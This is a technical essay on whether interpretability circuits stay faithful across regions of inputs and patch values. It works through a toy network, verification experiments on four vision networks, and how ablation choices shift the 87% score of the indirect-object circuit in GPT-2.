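$$\forall \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\overline{C}}(\mathcal{Z}): \quad \|f_C(x_j \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x_j)\| \le \delta.$$

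The patch values for all components outside the circuit have to come from the same input. This rules out combinations of activations that the network never produces in the region.

In the toy network, if $x$ stays at 0.98 and $h_2$ takes the value it has at 1.03, the circuit outputs $0.98 + 0.3 = 1.28$, while the model outputs 0.98. The error is again 0.3, so $\{h_1\}$ fails this test too. It fails whichever constant researchers used during discovery, because the definition no longer contains one. For the prompt about John and Mary, patching robustness would mean that the circuit's result does not depend on the exact activations taken from the sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi.

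A circuit can have both properties and still fail when the input and the patch change at the same time. Suppose the reference input is 1.015 and the radius is 0.015, so the region runs from 1.00 to 1.03, and the fixed patch is 0.15. Varying the input alone gives an error of at most 0.15, and so does varying the patch alone. But if the circuit runs on 1.00 with $h_2$ taken from 1.03, it outputs 1.30 where the model outputs 1.00. Hadad and colleagues therefore check a joint condition in one of their experiments, which covers every pairing of an input from one region with a patch from another.

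### Why random tests miss the failure

In the toy network, testing more points inside the region would be more likely to reveal the failure. Under zero patching, $\{h_1\}$ fails on inputs between 1.02 and 1.03, which is 10% of the interval from 0.93 to 1.03. Three random inputs from the interval have a $0.9^3$, or about 73%, chance of all missing the failing part. With 20 inputs, the chance is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

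When a network has many inputs, random draws almost never find the circuit's failures. Suppose the network takes $n$ numbers instead of one and applies the same function to their average. Each number starts at 0.98 and can move by up to 0.05. The circuit still fails when the average exceeds 1.02, but random changes to separate inputs partly cancel, so the average tends to stay close to 0.98. The failing share of the region falls from 10% for one input to 2% for two and 0.45% for three. For $n = 784$, the number of pixels in an image of a handwritten digit, the share is below one in $10^{108}$ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random numbers. The worst case is unchanged, because raising every input by 0.05 still gives an error of 0.3.

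Research on image classifiers describes the same contrast. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example of a linear classifier for which the smallest perturbation that changes the decision has size 0.1, regardless of the number of dimensions. The amount of random noise the classifier tolerates grows with the dimension, and at 2,500 dimensions it is at least 15 times the size of that smallest perturbation. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi (2016) proves related bounds for nonlinear classifiers, which depend on how sharply the boundary between classes curves. These results concern the decisions of a single network, but the same geometry applies to the gap between a circuit and its model where that gap changes roughly linearly with the input.

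Researchers can also search for failures by following the gradient of the gap, changing the input in whichever direction increases the gap fastest. This often works far better than random draws. In the toy network, however, a search that starts below 1 never moves, because the gap is zero everywhere in that region. In the version with 784 inputs, nearly every random starting point has an average below 1, so the search almost always gets stuck there too.

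### What continuity does guarantee

If the gap between circuit and model at a tested input is strictly below δ, it stays below δ in some neighbourhood of that input. This is because the networks in question are continuous, even when researchers hold some components at fixed values, so the gap also varies continuously. An arbitrarily small step can break the circuit only when the gap equals δ exactly, as it does at 1.02 in the toy network. Hadad and colleagues' claim that "even infinitesimal perturbations break the faithfulness of sampling-based circuits" is therefore too strong, taken literally, for circuits whose gap is below δ. In their experiments, too, sampled circuits stayed faithful more often when the radius was smaller.

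The test does not measure how large the neighbourhood is. In the toy network, the neighbourhood extends 0.04 above 0.98, to 1.02. Changing the second component to $1000\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.981)$ leaves its output at zero for inputs 0.90 and 0.98, so every test on those inputs gives the same result, but the safe distance above 0.98 shrinks to 0.0012.

To get a radius, researchers need to know how fast the gap can change. A function's Lipschitz constant $L$ is a limit on its steepness: if the input moves by a distance $r$, the output moves by at most $L \times r$. If $L$ is such a limit for the gap, and the gap at a tested input $x$ is $g(x)$, then the circuit is safe within a radius of at least

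$$r = \frac{\delta - g(x)}{L}.$$

In the original toy network, $L$ is 10, so the formula guarantees a radius of $0.2/10 = 0.02$ around 0.98. The true radius is twice that, but the guarantee is sound, so a finite number of tests can establish a claim about a continuous region. Each test with zero error covers an interval of length 0.04, so three well-placed tests will either cover the region or find the failure. With 784 inputs, the same procedure needs $3^{784}$ tests, or about $10^{374}$.

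For language models, even a useful value of $L$ is hard to get. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that the standard attention step in transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A finite constant exists within a bounded region, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the known upper bound on it grows with the length of the text and the size of the inputs.

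*Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) obtains a whole transformer's constant by multiplying those of its layers. When a component adds its output to the residual stream, that step's constant is one plus the component's. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with two such steps each, so if each component had a constant of only 1, the model's constant would be $2^{24}$, about 17 million. The gap between circuit and model can change as fast as the two combined, so if the gap were one unit below the tolerance, the guaranteed radius would be $3 \times 10^{-8}$. The true radius might be vastly larger, but neither this calculation nor the test would show it.

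### How pruning can use up the margin

The formula also suggests that the search itself may make circuits fragile. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, supported only by indirect evidence. The greedy search of Hadad and colleagues starts with the full network, goes through the components in order, and removes each one if the remaining circuit is still within δ of the model on the tested inputs. ACDC limits how much each removal can add to the error, whereas this search limits the total. Because it removes every component it can within that limit, it will often finish with an error close to δ on at least one tested input. Then $\delta - g(x)$ is small, and so is the guaranteed radius.

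Suppose the toy network has a third component, $h_3$, that always outputs 0.15. Zero patching removes it along with $h_2$, because the resulting error of 0.15 on both tested inputs is still within tolerance. For $x > 1$, however, the error is $0.15 + 10(x - 1)$, which passes the tolerance of 0.2 at $x = 1.005$ instead of 1.02, so the failing share of the interval rises from 10% to 25%.

Errors from different removals can also cancel. If $h_3$ always outputs −0.15, removing it uses as much of the tolerance on the tested inputs, but the error at 1.03 is $0.3 - 0.15 = 0.15$, and the circuit passes throughout the region. So a small margin makes failure more likely but not certain.

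The available evidence is mixed. Hadad and colleagues repeated their search with looser tolerances on two networks, one that recognises handwritten digits and one that predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from an image of the runway. The search removed more components at looser tolerances, shrinking the average digit circuit from 19.7 neurons at δ = 0.5 to 9.4 at δ = 3 and the average runway circuit from 6.8 filters at δ = 0.5 to 5.4 at δ = 1.2. But the share of input-robust circuits rose on the digits and fell on the runway images. A more direct test of the argument would compare the error left on the tested images with the distance to the nearest failure.

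### Text has no small changes

A word can't change by a thousandth, as a brightness value can, but researchers can move its embedding, the vector that represents it, by any amount. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that regions in this embedding space are the wrong test for language. Almost all the vectors near a word's embedding correspond to no word, and a failure at one of them can invalidate a region even if none of the actual words in it cause a failure. Distance in the space is also a poor guide to meaning. "Good" and "bad" often lie close together, while no word-for-word substitution leads from "the movie was good" to "an enjoyable thriller". La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose generating variants by linguistic rules, such as negation, and requiring that a model's performance on them drop by no more than a set amount.

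Part of this criticism applies only to tests of whether a classifier keeps its answer when its input changes. Such a test wrongly penalises a classifier for changing its answer when "good" becomes "bad". A faithful circuit, however, should change its answer whenever the full model does.

The continuous test can be stricter than necessary. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska prove that robustness over a continuous region implies robustness for every real word in it, but that the reverse is generally false. In the toy network, for example, if the only legitimate inputs were multiples of 0.02, the failure at 1.03 would not count, and the circuit would be within tolerance on every legitimate input between 0.93 and 1.03. The largest error on those inputs would be exactly 0.2, at 1.02.

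Restricting the claim to real text makes the region finite, and if it is small enough, researchers can test all of it. One template with 100 possible names has 9,900 ways to fill the roles of John and Mary, and testing all of them would prove a claim about that set. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for arbitrary text. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{70}$ possible prompts of 15 tokens, and agreement on a thousand of them doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest.

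Researchers also use vectors that no text produces, such as averages over many prompts, noisy embeddings and the mixtures in EAP-IG. If a circuit's score depends on one such vector, a slightly different vector might not have given a similar score.

A region in embedding space misses ordinary changes to the text that change the vectors by a large amount. For example, a proof about a small region around the John and Mary prompt would not cover the prompts to which Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day".

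### Worst cases can be unnatural

In the 784-input version of the toy network, the circuit fails on less than one part in $10^{108}$ of the region. Someone who wants to know how the circuit performs on typical inputs can reasonably ignore these failures. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, face a version of this question in a 67-million-parameter language model. They vary the model's weights instead of its inputs, so their results measure neither of the two properties defined above, but the logic resembles that of patching robustness.

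Bushnaq and colleagues split the model's weight matrices into 38,912 simple pieces, of which about 10,000 are in use. A second network estimates which pieces matter at each position in a text, and on average about 205 do. It should be possible to remove the rest in any combination, and to any degree, without changing the output. The requirement is this strict because two pieces may cancel each other, so that removing either one alters the output but removing both does not. A test that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once would wrongly count both as unimportant. Testing every combination would take far too many runs, so they train with random partial removals and also with removals optimised to do as much damage as possible.

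Random removals do little harm. The model's average prediction loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rises from 2.71 to 2.84. For the optimised removals they report the KL divergence from the original model, which is a different scale:

| Steps of optimisation | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

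After 20 search steps, the model's text still makes some sense, but after 160 its predictions have almost nothing in common with the original model's. A researcher who stopped at 20 steps would have thought the decomposition fairly robust. Surviving a short search is therefore weak evidence that a decomposition would survive a longer one, even if it was trained against this kind of attack. Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless think complete robustness to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable. They expect methods that learn a mask over components to do badly when components are partially removed, because those methods test only the mask they have learned.

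Patching robustness is less open to the objection that it tests unnatural cases. In the toy network, an error by $\{h_1\}$ when $h_2$ is 5 does not count against it, because that value requires an input of 1.5, far outside the region. Bushnaq and colleagues' optimiser has no such restriction and can combine removals in ways that no input would cause. The objection applies more strongly to input robustness, because a box around an image contains patterns of pixel noise that no camera would record.

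Much therefore depends on the choice of radius. Hadad and colleagues warn that a large ε brings in unrealistic images and a small one makes the circuits trivial. In the toy network, with ε = 0.01 around the input 0.98, holding both components at their values for 0.98 would give an error of at most 0.01, so an empty circuit would pass. Hadad and colleagues' own search returned an empty circuit in one run on handwritten digits. For their main experiments, they took most of their radii from a competition for verification software.

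Finding a counterexample also does not show how much of the region fails. The verifier's verdict is the same whether the failing inputs fill a tenth of the region or one part in $10^{108}$. It refutes the claim that the circuit matches the model everywhere in the region and that the omitted components can be ignored there. To support a claim about average performance, researchers need an estimate of how often the circuit fails, which a worst-case test does not provide.

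### The model itself may be erratic

A circuit might also fail because the model's output changes abruptly within the region. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports experiments that gradually shift the activations just after the first layer from one prompt's to another's. The output hardly changes most of the way, then changes sharply at a boundary. Models with random weights don't show this pattern, and the boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) studies the same stretches of little change by rotating an early-layer activation, without changing its length, until the response near the end of the model passes a threshold.

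Such boundaries can make a good circuit look bad. Suppose a model's output climbs from 0 to 10 as the input goes from 1.000 to 1.001, and the circuit's output makes the same climb between 1.001 and 1.002. They agree almost everywhere, and a person studying the circuit would correctly learn that the output switches near 1. But at 1.001 the gap is 10, so the circuit fails at any reasonable tolerance.

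An abrupt change in the model's behavior does not by itself make a circuit fail, because both definitions compare the circuit with the model and neither requires the output to stay constant. In the original toy network, the model's slope jumps from 1 to 11 at $x = 1$. A circuit containing both components matches the model exactly, while $\{h_1\}$ fails because it lacks the component that causes the jump. A circuit's output can also vary where the model's is flat, because patching the complement can move activations away from the values at which the model is stable.

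A comparison of two versions of a language model suggests that the model's own stability matters for circuits. One version had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed to cause mistakes. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that on the indirect object task, the adversarially trained version needed 1,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness, while the ordinary one needed 4,000. For 95%, they needed 2,000 and 16,000. The two tied at 80–85%, and the ordinary version needed fewer edges at 70%. These scores come from finite tests, so they do not show that the smaller circuits stay faithful more reliably across a region of inputs.

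Researchers can tell an erratic model from a bad circuit by first checking how much the model's output changes across the region. If it barely changes but the circuit's output still differs from it by more than the tolerance, the abrupt change comes from the circuit. If the model's output changes sharply, researchers can shrink the region until it lies on one side of the boundary where the change occurs, or keep the boundary inside and accept that the circuit has to reproduce its location accurately.

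## How often do sampled circuits break when a whole region is checked?

Hadad and colleagues measured this on four small vision networks. They searched for each circuit using three images, as a sampling-based method would, and then used a verifier to check every image within a small distance of those three. A verifier is a program that proves a property for all inputs in a region, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. Between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits passed, depending on the network.

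### Joining the circuit to the model

A verifier normally checks one network. The user gives a range for each input and a condition on the outputs, and the verifier looks for an input within range that breaks the condition. Checking faithfulness means comparing two networks, the model and the circuit, so Hadad and colleagues join them into one, which they call a siamese encoding. They copy the model, fix everything outside the circuit in the copy at its patch value, and feed the same image to both. For handwritten digits, the joined network has 20 outputs, ten logits from the model and ten from the circuit, and the condition is that the two logits for the correct digit differ by at most δ.

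The comparison works because the circuit and the model share an input. For example, a circuit that keeps both components of the toy network $f(x) = x + 10\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ matches the model exactly. On inputs from 0.93 to 1.03, a verifier that bounded the two networks separately would establish only that each output lies between 0.93 and 1.33. Those bounds allow a gap of up to 0.4, so the check would fail at a tolerance of 0.2. In the joined network, both outputs depend on the same $x$, and a verifier that tracks this dependence can prove that the gap is zero.

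The verifier in these experiments, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds on the gap over the whole region. If both bounds lie within the tolerance, the property holds. If they don't, the bounds may be too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one more tightly. In the toy network, it could treat inputs below 1, where the second component is inactive, separately from inputs above 1. Hadad and colleagues allowed 45 seconds of this splitting per query and recorded the result as unknown if that was not enough.

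Checking patching robustness requires a different joined network, because the circuit's input stays fixed and the patch values vary. The full model runs on any image $z$ in the region, while the circuit runs on the reference image $x$. Every component outside the circuit takes its activation from the model's run on $z$. The verifier then compares the circuit's logit with the model's precomputed logit on $x$.

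### Four networks and about a hundred circuits for each

The networks come from earlier research on verification, apart from the digit network, which Hadad and colleagues trained themselves. These are the settings for the main test of input robustness:

| Dataset | Images | Parts the search can remove | Circuits | Radius ε | Tolerance δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 72 filters | 100 | 0.015 | 2.0 |
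| MNIST | handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 100 | 0.010 | 2.0 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 48 filters | 129 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| TaxiNet | runway seen from a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 100 | 0.005 | 0.92 |

The paper lists 31 neurons for the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34, and the paper's percentages are based on 34. This network has 10,479 parameters and classifies 95.2% of test images correctly. The runway network outputs a number instead of a class. Its tolerance of 0.92 equals its typical error, so a circuit is allowed to differ from the model by about as much as the model typically differs from the correct value.

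Each circuit comes from a batch of three test images that the network handles correctly. For the runway network, that means an error below 0.2 on each image. The greedy search goes from the last layer to the first and uses zero as the patch value.

Hadad and colleagues ran this search in two ways. The sampling version tests faithfulness on the three images alone. The proving version uses the verifier to check every image within ε of any of the three, and removes a component only if the verifier returns a proof. Afterwards, they used the verifier to check the sampled circuits over the same regions.

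### Most sampled circuits failed

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time per circuit, sampled | Time per circuit, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

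All the proved circuits hold over the region by construction, because the proving search never makes a removal that would break the guarantee. In the experiment, they were between 2% and 26% larger on average than the sampled ones, and each took between three and fifty minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second.

The percentages exclude circuits for which the verifier ran out of time, which were 5% on the runway images and under 2% elsewhere. The runway figure therefore means that 9 of 95 circuits passed. If all five undecided circuits had also passed, the share would still be only 14%.

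A circuit counts as failing if it leaves the tolerance near any one of its three images, so the success rate for single images must be at least as high as the rate for batches. On the digits it could be anywhere from 19% (if every failing circuit fails near all three images) to 73% (if every failing circuit fails near just one). The batch results don't give the single-image rate, which a reader would need to judge how far to trust a circuit around one particular image.

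Size alone does not explain the failures. On the traffic signs, the proved circuits averaged less than one filter more than the sampled ones, yet only 27.6% of the sampled circuits stayed faithful across the whole region. For one roundabout sign, the sampled circuit failed with 35 filters, while the proved one had 26. Hadad and colleagues compared these two circuits using Grad-CAM, which maps the image areas that contribute most to a class's score. The proved circuit's map resembled the full model's and hardly changed when they perturbed the image, whereas the sampled circuit's map shifted. They chose this pair as an illustration, so it does not show how often such a shift accompanies a failure.

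### The failure rate depends on the radius

Every sampled circuit holds at a radius of zero, because the search has checked it on the images themselves. The share that holds then falls as the region grows:

| Dataset | ε | Sampled circuits that hold | Average size of proved circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 46.0% | 14.5 of 34 |
| MNIST | 0.009 | 25.3% | 15.8 of 34 |
| MNIST | 0.010 | 19.2% | 15.8 of 34 |
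| MNIST | 0.050 | 0% | 28.8 of 34 |
| TaxiNet | 0.001 | 62.2% | 6.1 of 8 |
| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 9.5% | 6.8 of 8 |
| TaxiNet | 0.010 | 2.0% | 7.9 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.007 | 73.7% | 18.0 of 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.012 | 58.1% | 18.9 of 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 46.5% | 19.2 of 72 |

The failure rate of sampled circuits depends on the radius chosen, so no single number in this table represents it. With other defensible radii, the main result for the colour photographs could have been that nearly three quarters of the circuits held. The results also don't support the remark about "infinitesimal" perturbations, because the smallest radius tested was 0.001, at which most of the runway circuits held and most of the traffic-sign circuits didn't. In their ICLR abstract, Hadad and colleagues claim only that their circuits have substantially stronger guarantees, which the experiments support.

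If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does in such networks, a radius of 0.001 is smaller than one step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, which is about 0.004. The regions around the traffic signs would then contain no other image that such a file could store, so any failure there would be on an image that a camera saving 8-bit files would not produce.

At the largest radii, the proved circuits keep nearly the whole network, so the guarantee gives little information about which parts matter. The search kept some of these neurons only because the verifier could not finish a proof in time. The tolerance applies only to the logit of the correct digit, so the nine output neurons for the other digits cannot affect the result. With unlimited verification time, the search would remove all nine and leave at most 25 neurons, but the average proved circuit at ε = 0.05 has 28.8.

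### Changing the tolerance or the metric

With the radius fixed, loosening the tolerance from δ = 0.5 to δ = 3 raised the share of sampled digit circuits that held from 15.6% to 34.0%. On the runway images, loosening it from δ = 0.5 to δ = 1.2 lowered the share from 32.1% to 6.1%. This may be because the runway network has only eight filters, so each extra removal that a looser tolerance allows takes out a large part of the computation.

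The choice of metric made a bigger difference. On the digits, Hadad and colleagues also tried a test that requires the correct digit to stay ahead of the runner-up by at least half of the model's original margin. The sampled circuits found with this test averaged 5.2 neurons, and 73.0% of the circuits held over the region. A third test required each of the ten logits to stay within 4.0 of the model's. Its sampled circuits averaged 25.6 neurons, and 6.0% of the circuits held.

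On the digits, sampled circuits mostly passed when the test checked which digit wins, and mostly failed when it checked the exact score. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers who only need the circuit to give the model's answer. But each circuit was judged by the same metric the search used to find it, so the 73.0% figure does not mean that the 12.6-neuron circuits from the main experiment would keep the right digit ahead.

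### What the sampled circuits left out

The sampled and proved circuits share most of their components. On the digits at the main radius, about 11.7 of the 12.6 neurons in an average sampled circuit also appeared in the proved circuit for the same batch. An average of 4.1 neurons appeared only in the proved circuit, and 0.8 only in the sampled one. As the radius grew to 0.05, the first average rose to 16.1 and the second fell to 0.13.

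At least on this network, a sampled circuit is therefore wrong mainly because it leaves neurons out. The proving search usually keeps the neurons in the sampled circuit, but it usually also finds others that can't be ignored. The overlap is partly built in, since both searches visit the neurons in the same order and apply the same tolerance, and at large radii the proved circuit contains nearly every neuron anyway.

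### Varying the patch values

To test patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues repeated the sampling search with two kinds of patch value, zero and each component's average activation over 100 random training images. The verifier then checked the resulting circuits. They used larger radii than in the input tests on three of the four networks, reasoning that internal activations vary more widely. They also used stricter tolerances on three of the four.

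| Dataset | ε | δ | Zero-patched circuits that hold | Mean-patched circuits that hold | Average size: zero / mean / proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.1 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 0.010 | 0.5 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.010 | 0.92 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 | 176 s |

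Mean values gave no consistent advantage over zeros here, although they are often presented as a more realistic choice. They did somewhat better on two networks and worse on the other two, and most of the differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

The figures for the colour photographs are the least certain, because the verifier left 31% of the cases undecided even with a longer limit of 120 seconds. The true share for zero patching is between 32% and 63%, depending on the undecided cases. These circuits also contain about nine tenths of the network's filters, because a tolerance of 0.1 allows few to be removed.

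The results again depended heavily on the radius. On the digits, 87.0% of zero-patched and 93.0% of mean-patched circuits held at a radius of ε = 0.005, but only 1.2% of each held at 0.05. On the runway images, every mean-patched circuit held at 0.005 and none did at 0.05.

The proved circuits were sometimes smaller than the sampled ones. On the digits at ε = 0.005, they had 11.3 neurons on average, while the zero-patched circuits had 19.9. They can be smaller because zero patching sets the complement's activations to zero, while the patching-robustness test takes them from an almost identical image, so the complement still contributes nearly what it normally would. At a radius of zero, its contribution would be unchanged, and even an empty circuit would pass.

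The usual test in language models is different because patching in activations from the sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi removes the information the task depends on. An image within 0.01 of a handwritten 7 still shows the same 7, so the complement can still supply evidence of it. The definition would allow a wider region that includes other digits, but the experiments used only small regions around each image.

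Hadad and colleagues also varied the input and the patch together, using a third copy of the network, on 50 single-digit images. They asked how small a circuit with both guarantees could be. If adding components never spoils a valid circuit, then a valid circuit must contain at least one component from every set whose removal from the full network breaks either guarantee. The size of the smallest group of components that includes a member of every such set is therefore a lower bound on circuit size. They looked for sets of up to three neurons. Some of the circuits from the greedy search matched this bound, so no smaller circuit could have had both guarantees.

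### How much the comparison proves

The sampling search used only three images and no perturbed copies of them. It finished about 2,000 times faster than the proving search on the digits and about 18,000 times faster on the runway images. With a similar computing budget, a sampling method could have tested many more images, including ones chosen to make the circuit fail. If an image made the circuit fail, researchers could add it to the batch and run the search again. The experiments do not separate the benefit of a proof from the benefit of testing more than three images.

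Another easy comparison would have been to search with a tolerance of 0.5 and then verify at 2.0, which would leave a margin of at least 1.5 on every tested image. This would have shown how many failures come from pruning right up to the tolerance. Hadad and colleagues varied the tolerance for the search and the check together, so their results don't show how many failures a margin would prevent.

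The baseline is most similar to ACDC, though it removes whole neurons or filters instead of edges. Hadad and colleagues did not test EAP or EAP-IG, neither of which protects against the same kind of failure. Circuits from these two methods could fail at a higher or lower rate, especially because researchers choose the circuit's size directly.

None of the four networks is a language model, so the percentages should not be applied to circuits in GPT-2, where the components, patch values and metrics all differ. GPT-2 circuits might still fail in a similar way, because the circuits in these four networks passed their own tests and then broke under changes too small to see.

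### Tests on transformers

Later work has applied region checks to transformers, but not to test whether a discovered circuit matches its model's output. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to the John and Mary circuit by studying two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had identified as detecting the repeated name. For 60 prompts, they tried to prove that the word receiving the most attention stays the same when every coordinate of every token's vector can change by up to ε.

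At ε = 0.0005, the proof succeeded on all 60 prompts for one head and on one prompt for the other. At 0.001 the first head still passed on 95%, and at 0.002 it failed too. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the way to the nearest other token. On the unperturbed prompts, the first head showed the expected attention pattern all 60 times and the second only 36 times, so they overstate the case when they describe the difference between the heads as invisible to researchers inspecting single inputs. A proof can also fail because the method's bounds are too loose, even if the attention doesn't shift. And a head's attention could shift without changing the model's answer, or stay on the same word while the rest of the circuit fails.

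In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use a joined network much like the one for circuits to check replacements for parts of a language model. Researchers often use such replacements, which are more readable networks trained to imitate the original part. One example is a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations using a small number of active features. Ladner and Althoff subtract the replacement's output from the original's and bound the difference over a region built from synonyms.

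In GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers. The errors found by direct attack grew too, so loose proofs do not fully explain the increase. Current verifiers cannot carry a set of inputs through the whole model, so the region had to be built separately at each layer. The result therefore applies to single layers, and not directly to a circuit that runs from input to output.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, can handle much larger models, up to 7.6 billion parameters, because they don't check a whole region. Instead, they use a finite number of interventions to certify claims about circuits statistically, with a stated chance of error.

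*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) verifies whole circuits, but in models adapted for the purpose. In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, circuits of three and six edges produced the correct closing quotation mark or bracket on all 128 inputs for each task. Their outputs also stayed the same under any change of up to 0.01 per coordinate in the final residual stream. This perturbation is applied after the circuit has run, so it tests only the last step, from activations to answer.

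Somani's attempts at the scale of GPT-2 small are more informative about discovery. Small circuits extracted from examples repeatedly came close to perfect agreement on new prompts but did not reach it, and the only exact circuit for brackets kept all 144 attention heads. Somani obtained a three-edge circuit for quotation marks by replacing learned attention heads with short symbolic programs and adjusting how the model reads their output. The proof for this circuit covers 1,280 listed prompts and applies to the rebuilt model, not the original trained model.

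## Does the score of a language-model circuit survive a different ablation?

Current verifiers cannot check a circuit as large as the one for John and Mary over a continuous range of patch values, but researchers can change one detail of the test and see whether a published circuit keeps its score. Miller and colleagues did this in 2024 for three language-model circuits that others had found, and the scores often changed a great deal. They compared only a few patch values, whereas the vision experiments covered every value in a range. A large drop in score can refute the claim that a circuit is faithful under every test, but stable scores would not prove it.

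### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that together define a faithfulness test:

| Choice | Options | Original test of the John and Mary circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, sparse features | heads |
| Component type | nodes, edges, whole paths | nodes |
| Patch value | zero, noise, mean, resampled | mean |
| Token positions | all, or only those the circuit lists | those the circuit lists |
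| Direction | corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | corrupt a clean run |
| Set to patch | the circuit or its complement | complement |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

A path is a single chain of components from input to output. Patching whole paths is the most precise option, but it is rarely practical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Token positions matter because Wang and colleagues listed where in the sentence each head acts. The heads that detect a repeated name, for example, act at the second "John". A test can keep such a head's clean activation only at that position or at every position.

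Researchers can patch either the circuit or its complement, in either a clean or a corrupted run, which gives four tests. If the circuit is right, the model should still give its normal answer when they patch the complement with corrupted values in a clean run, or the circuit with clean values in a corrupted run. In the second case, however, a restored circuit head passes its clean value to every later component, including those outside the circuit, so information about John and Mary can reach the output by routes that the circuit does not contain. In the other two tests, patching the circuit with corrupted values in a clean run should destroy the behaviour, and restoring only the complement in a corrupted run should not bring it back.

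### How the 87% moves

With the settings in the table, Wang and colleagues recovered 87% of the logit difference. When Miller and colleagues patched edges instead of nodes, the scores rose substantially. They consider edges the right choice because Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges but tested it on nodes. When they patched edges and kept each head only at its listed positions, the median score was well over 100%, which is also a failure of faithfulness. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because this test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed.

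The circuit scored lower when ablated activations were replaced with resampled values than with means, though the difference was statistically clear only for nodes, not for edges. Treating all positions alike, instead of using the listed ones, also consistently lowered the score. The circuit scored higher when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John", than when it came second.

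The score also rose steadily with the number of corrupted prompts used to compute the mean. One likely reason is that an average over a few prompts still carries details of those prompts. With only one prompt, the mean is a resampled value, and circuits score lower with resampled values.

The order of the arithmetic makes a further difference. Write $M_i$ for the model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $F_i$ for the circuit's. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then divided, but it is just as natural to divide first:

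$$\frac{\sum_i F_i}{\sum_i M_i} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{F_i}{M_i}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's logit difference is 6 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 4.5 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences across prompts, then dividing the circuit's average by the model's, gives $6/6.5$, or 92%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 187.5%. The circuit's outputs are the same in both calculations, and neither prompt's score is close to 92%.

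Averaging first weights each prompt by the model's logit difference, so a prompt on which the model barely prefers Mary gets little weight. Dividing first weights all prompts equally, but the percentage can be enormous when the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's logit difference is −0.1 and the circuit's is 1, the score is −1,000%, although the two differ by only 1.1. On the real circuit, dividing first gave substantially higher scores, and a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. A tolerance on the difference between $F_i$ and $M_i$ would avoid this problem because it needs no division.

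### Two more circuits

The other two circuits showed similar swings in score. One completes variable names in the documentation of Python functions, in a small model with four layers of attention and no MLPs. Its discoverers had patched nodes with resampled values. When Miller and colleagues patched edges instead, means gave much higher scores than resampled values. They remark that the discoverers might have trusted their circuit significantly less if they had tested edges with resampled values, and more if they had used means. Keeping the heads only at their listed positions gave low scores, which suggests that the heads are also important at other positions in the prompt.

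The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Here the replacement values affect what a useless circuit would score. If researchers replace every activation with a mean, the model is right about 33% of the time, the same as guessing. If they instead resample, replacing every activation with its value from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, the model names that sport and is right 0% of the time. The circuit itself also scored 0% with resampled values but did far better with means. Its discoverers only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the low score doesn't contradict their claim.

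### A model whose circuit is known

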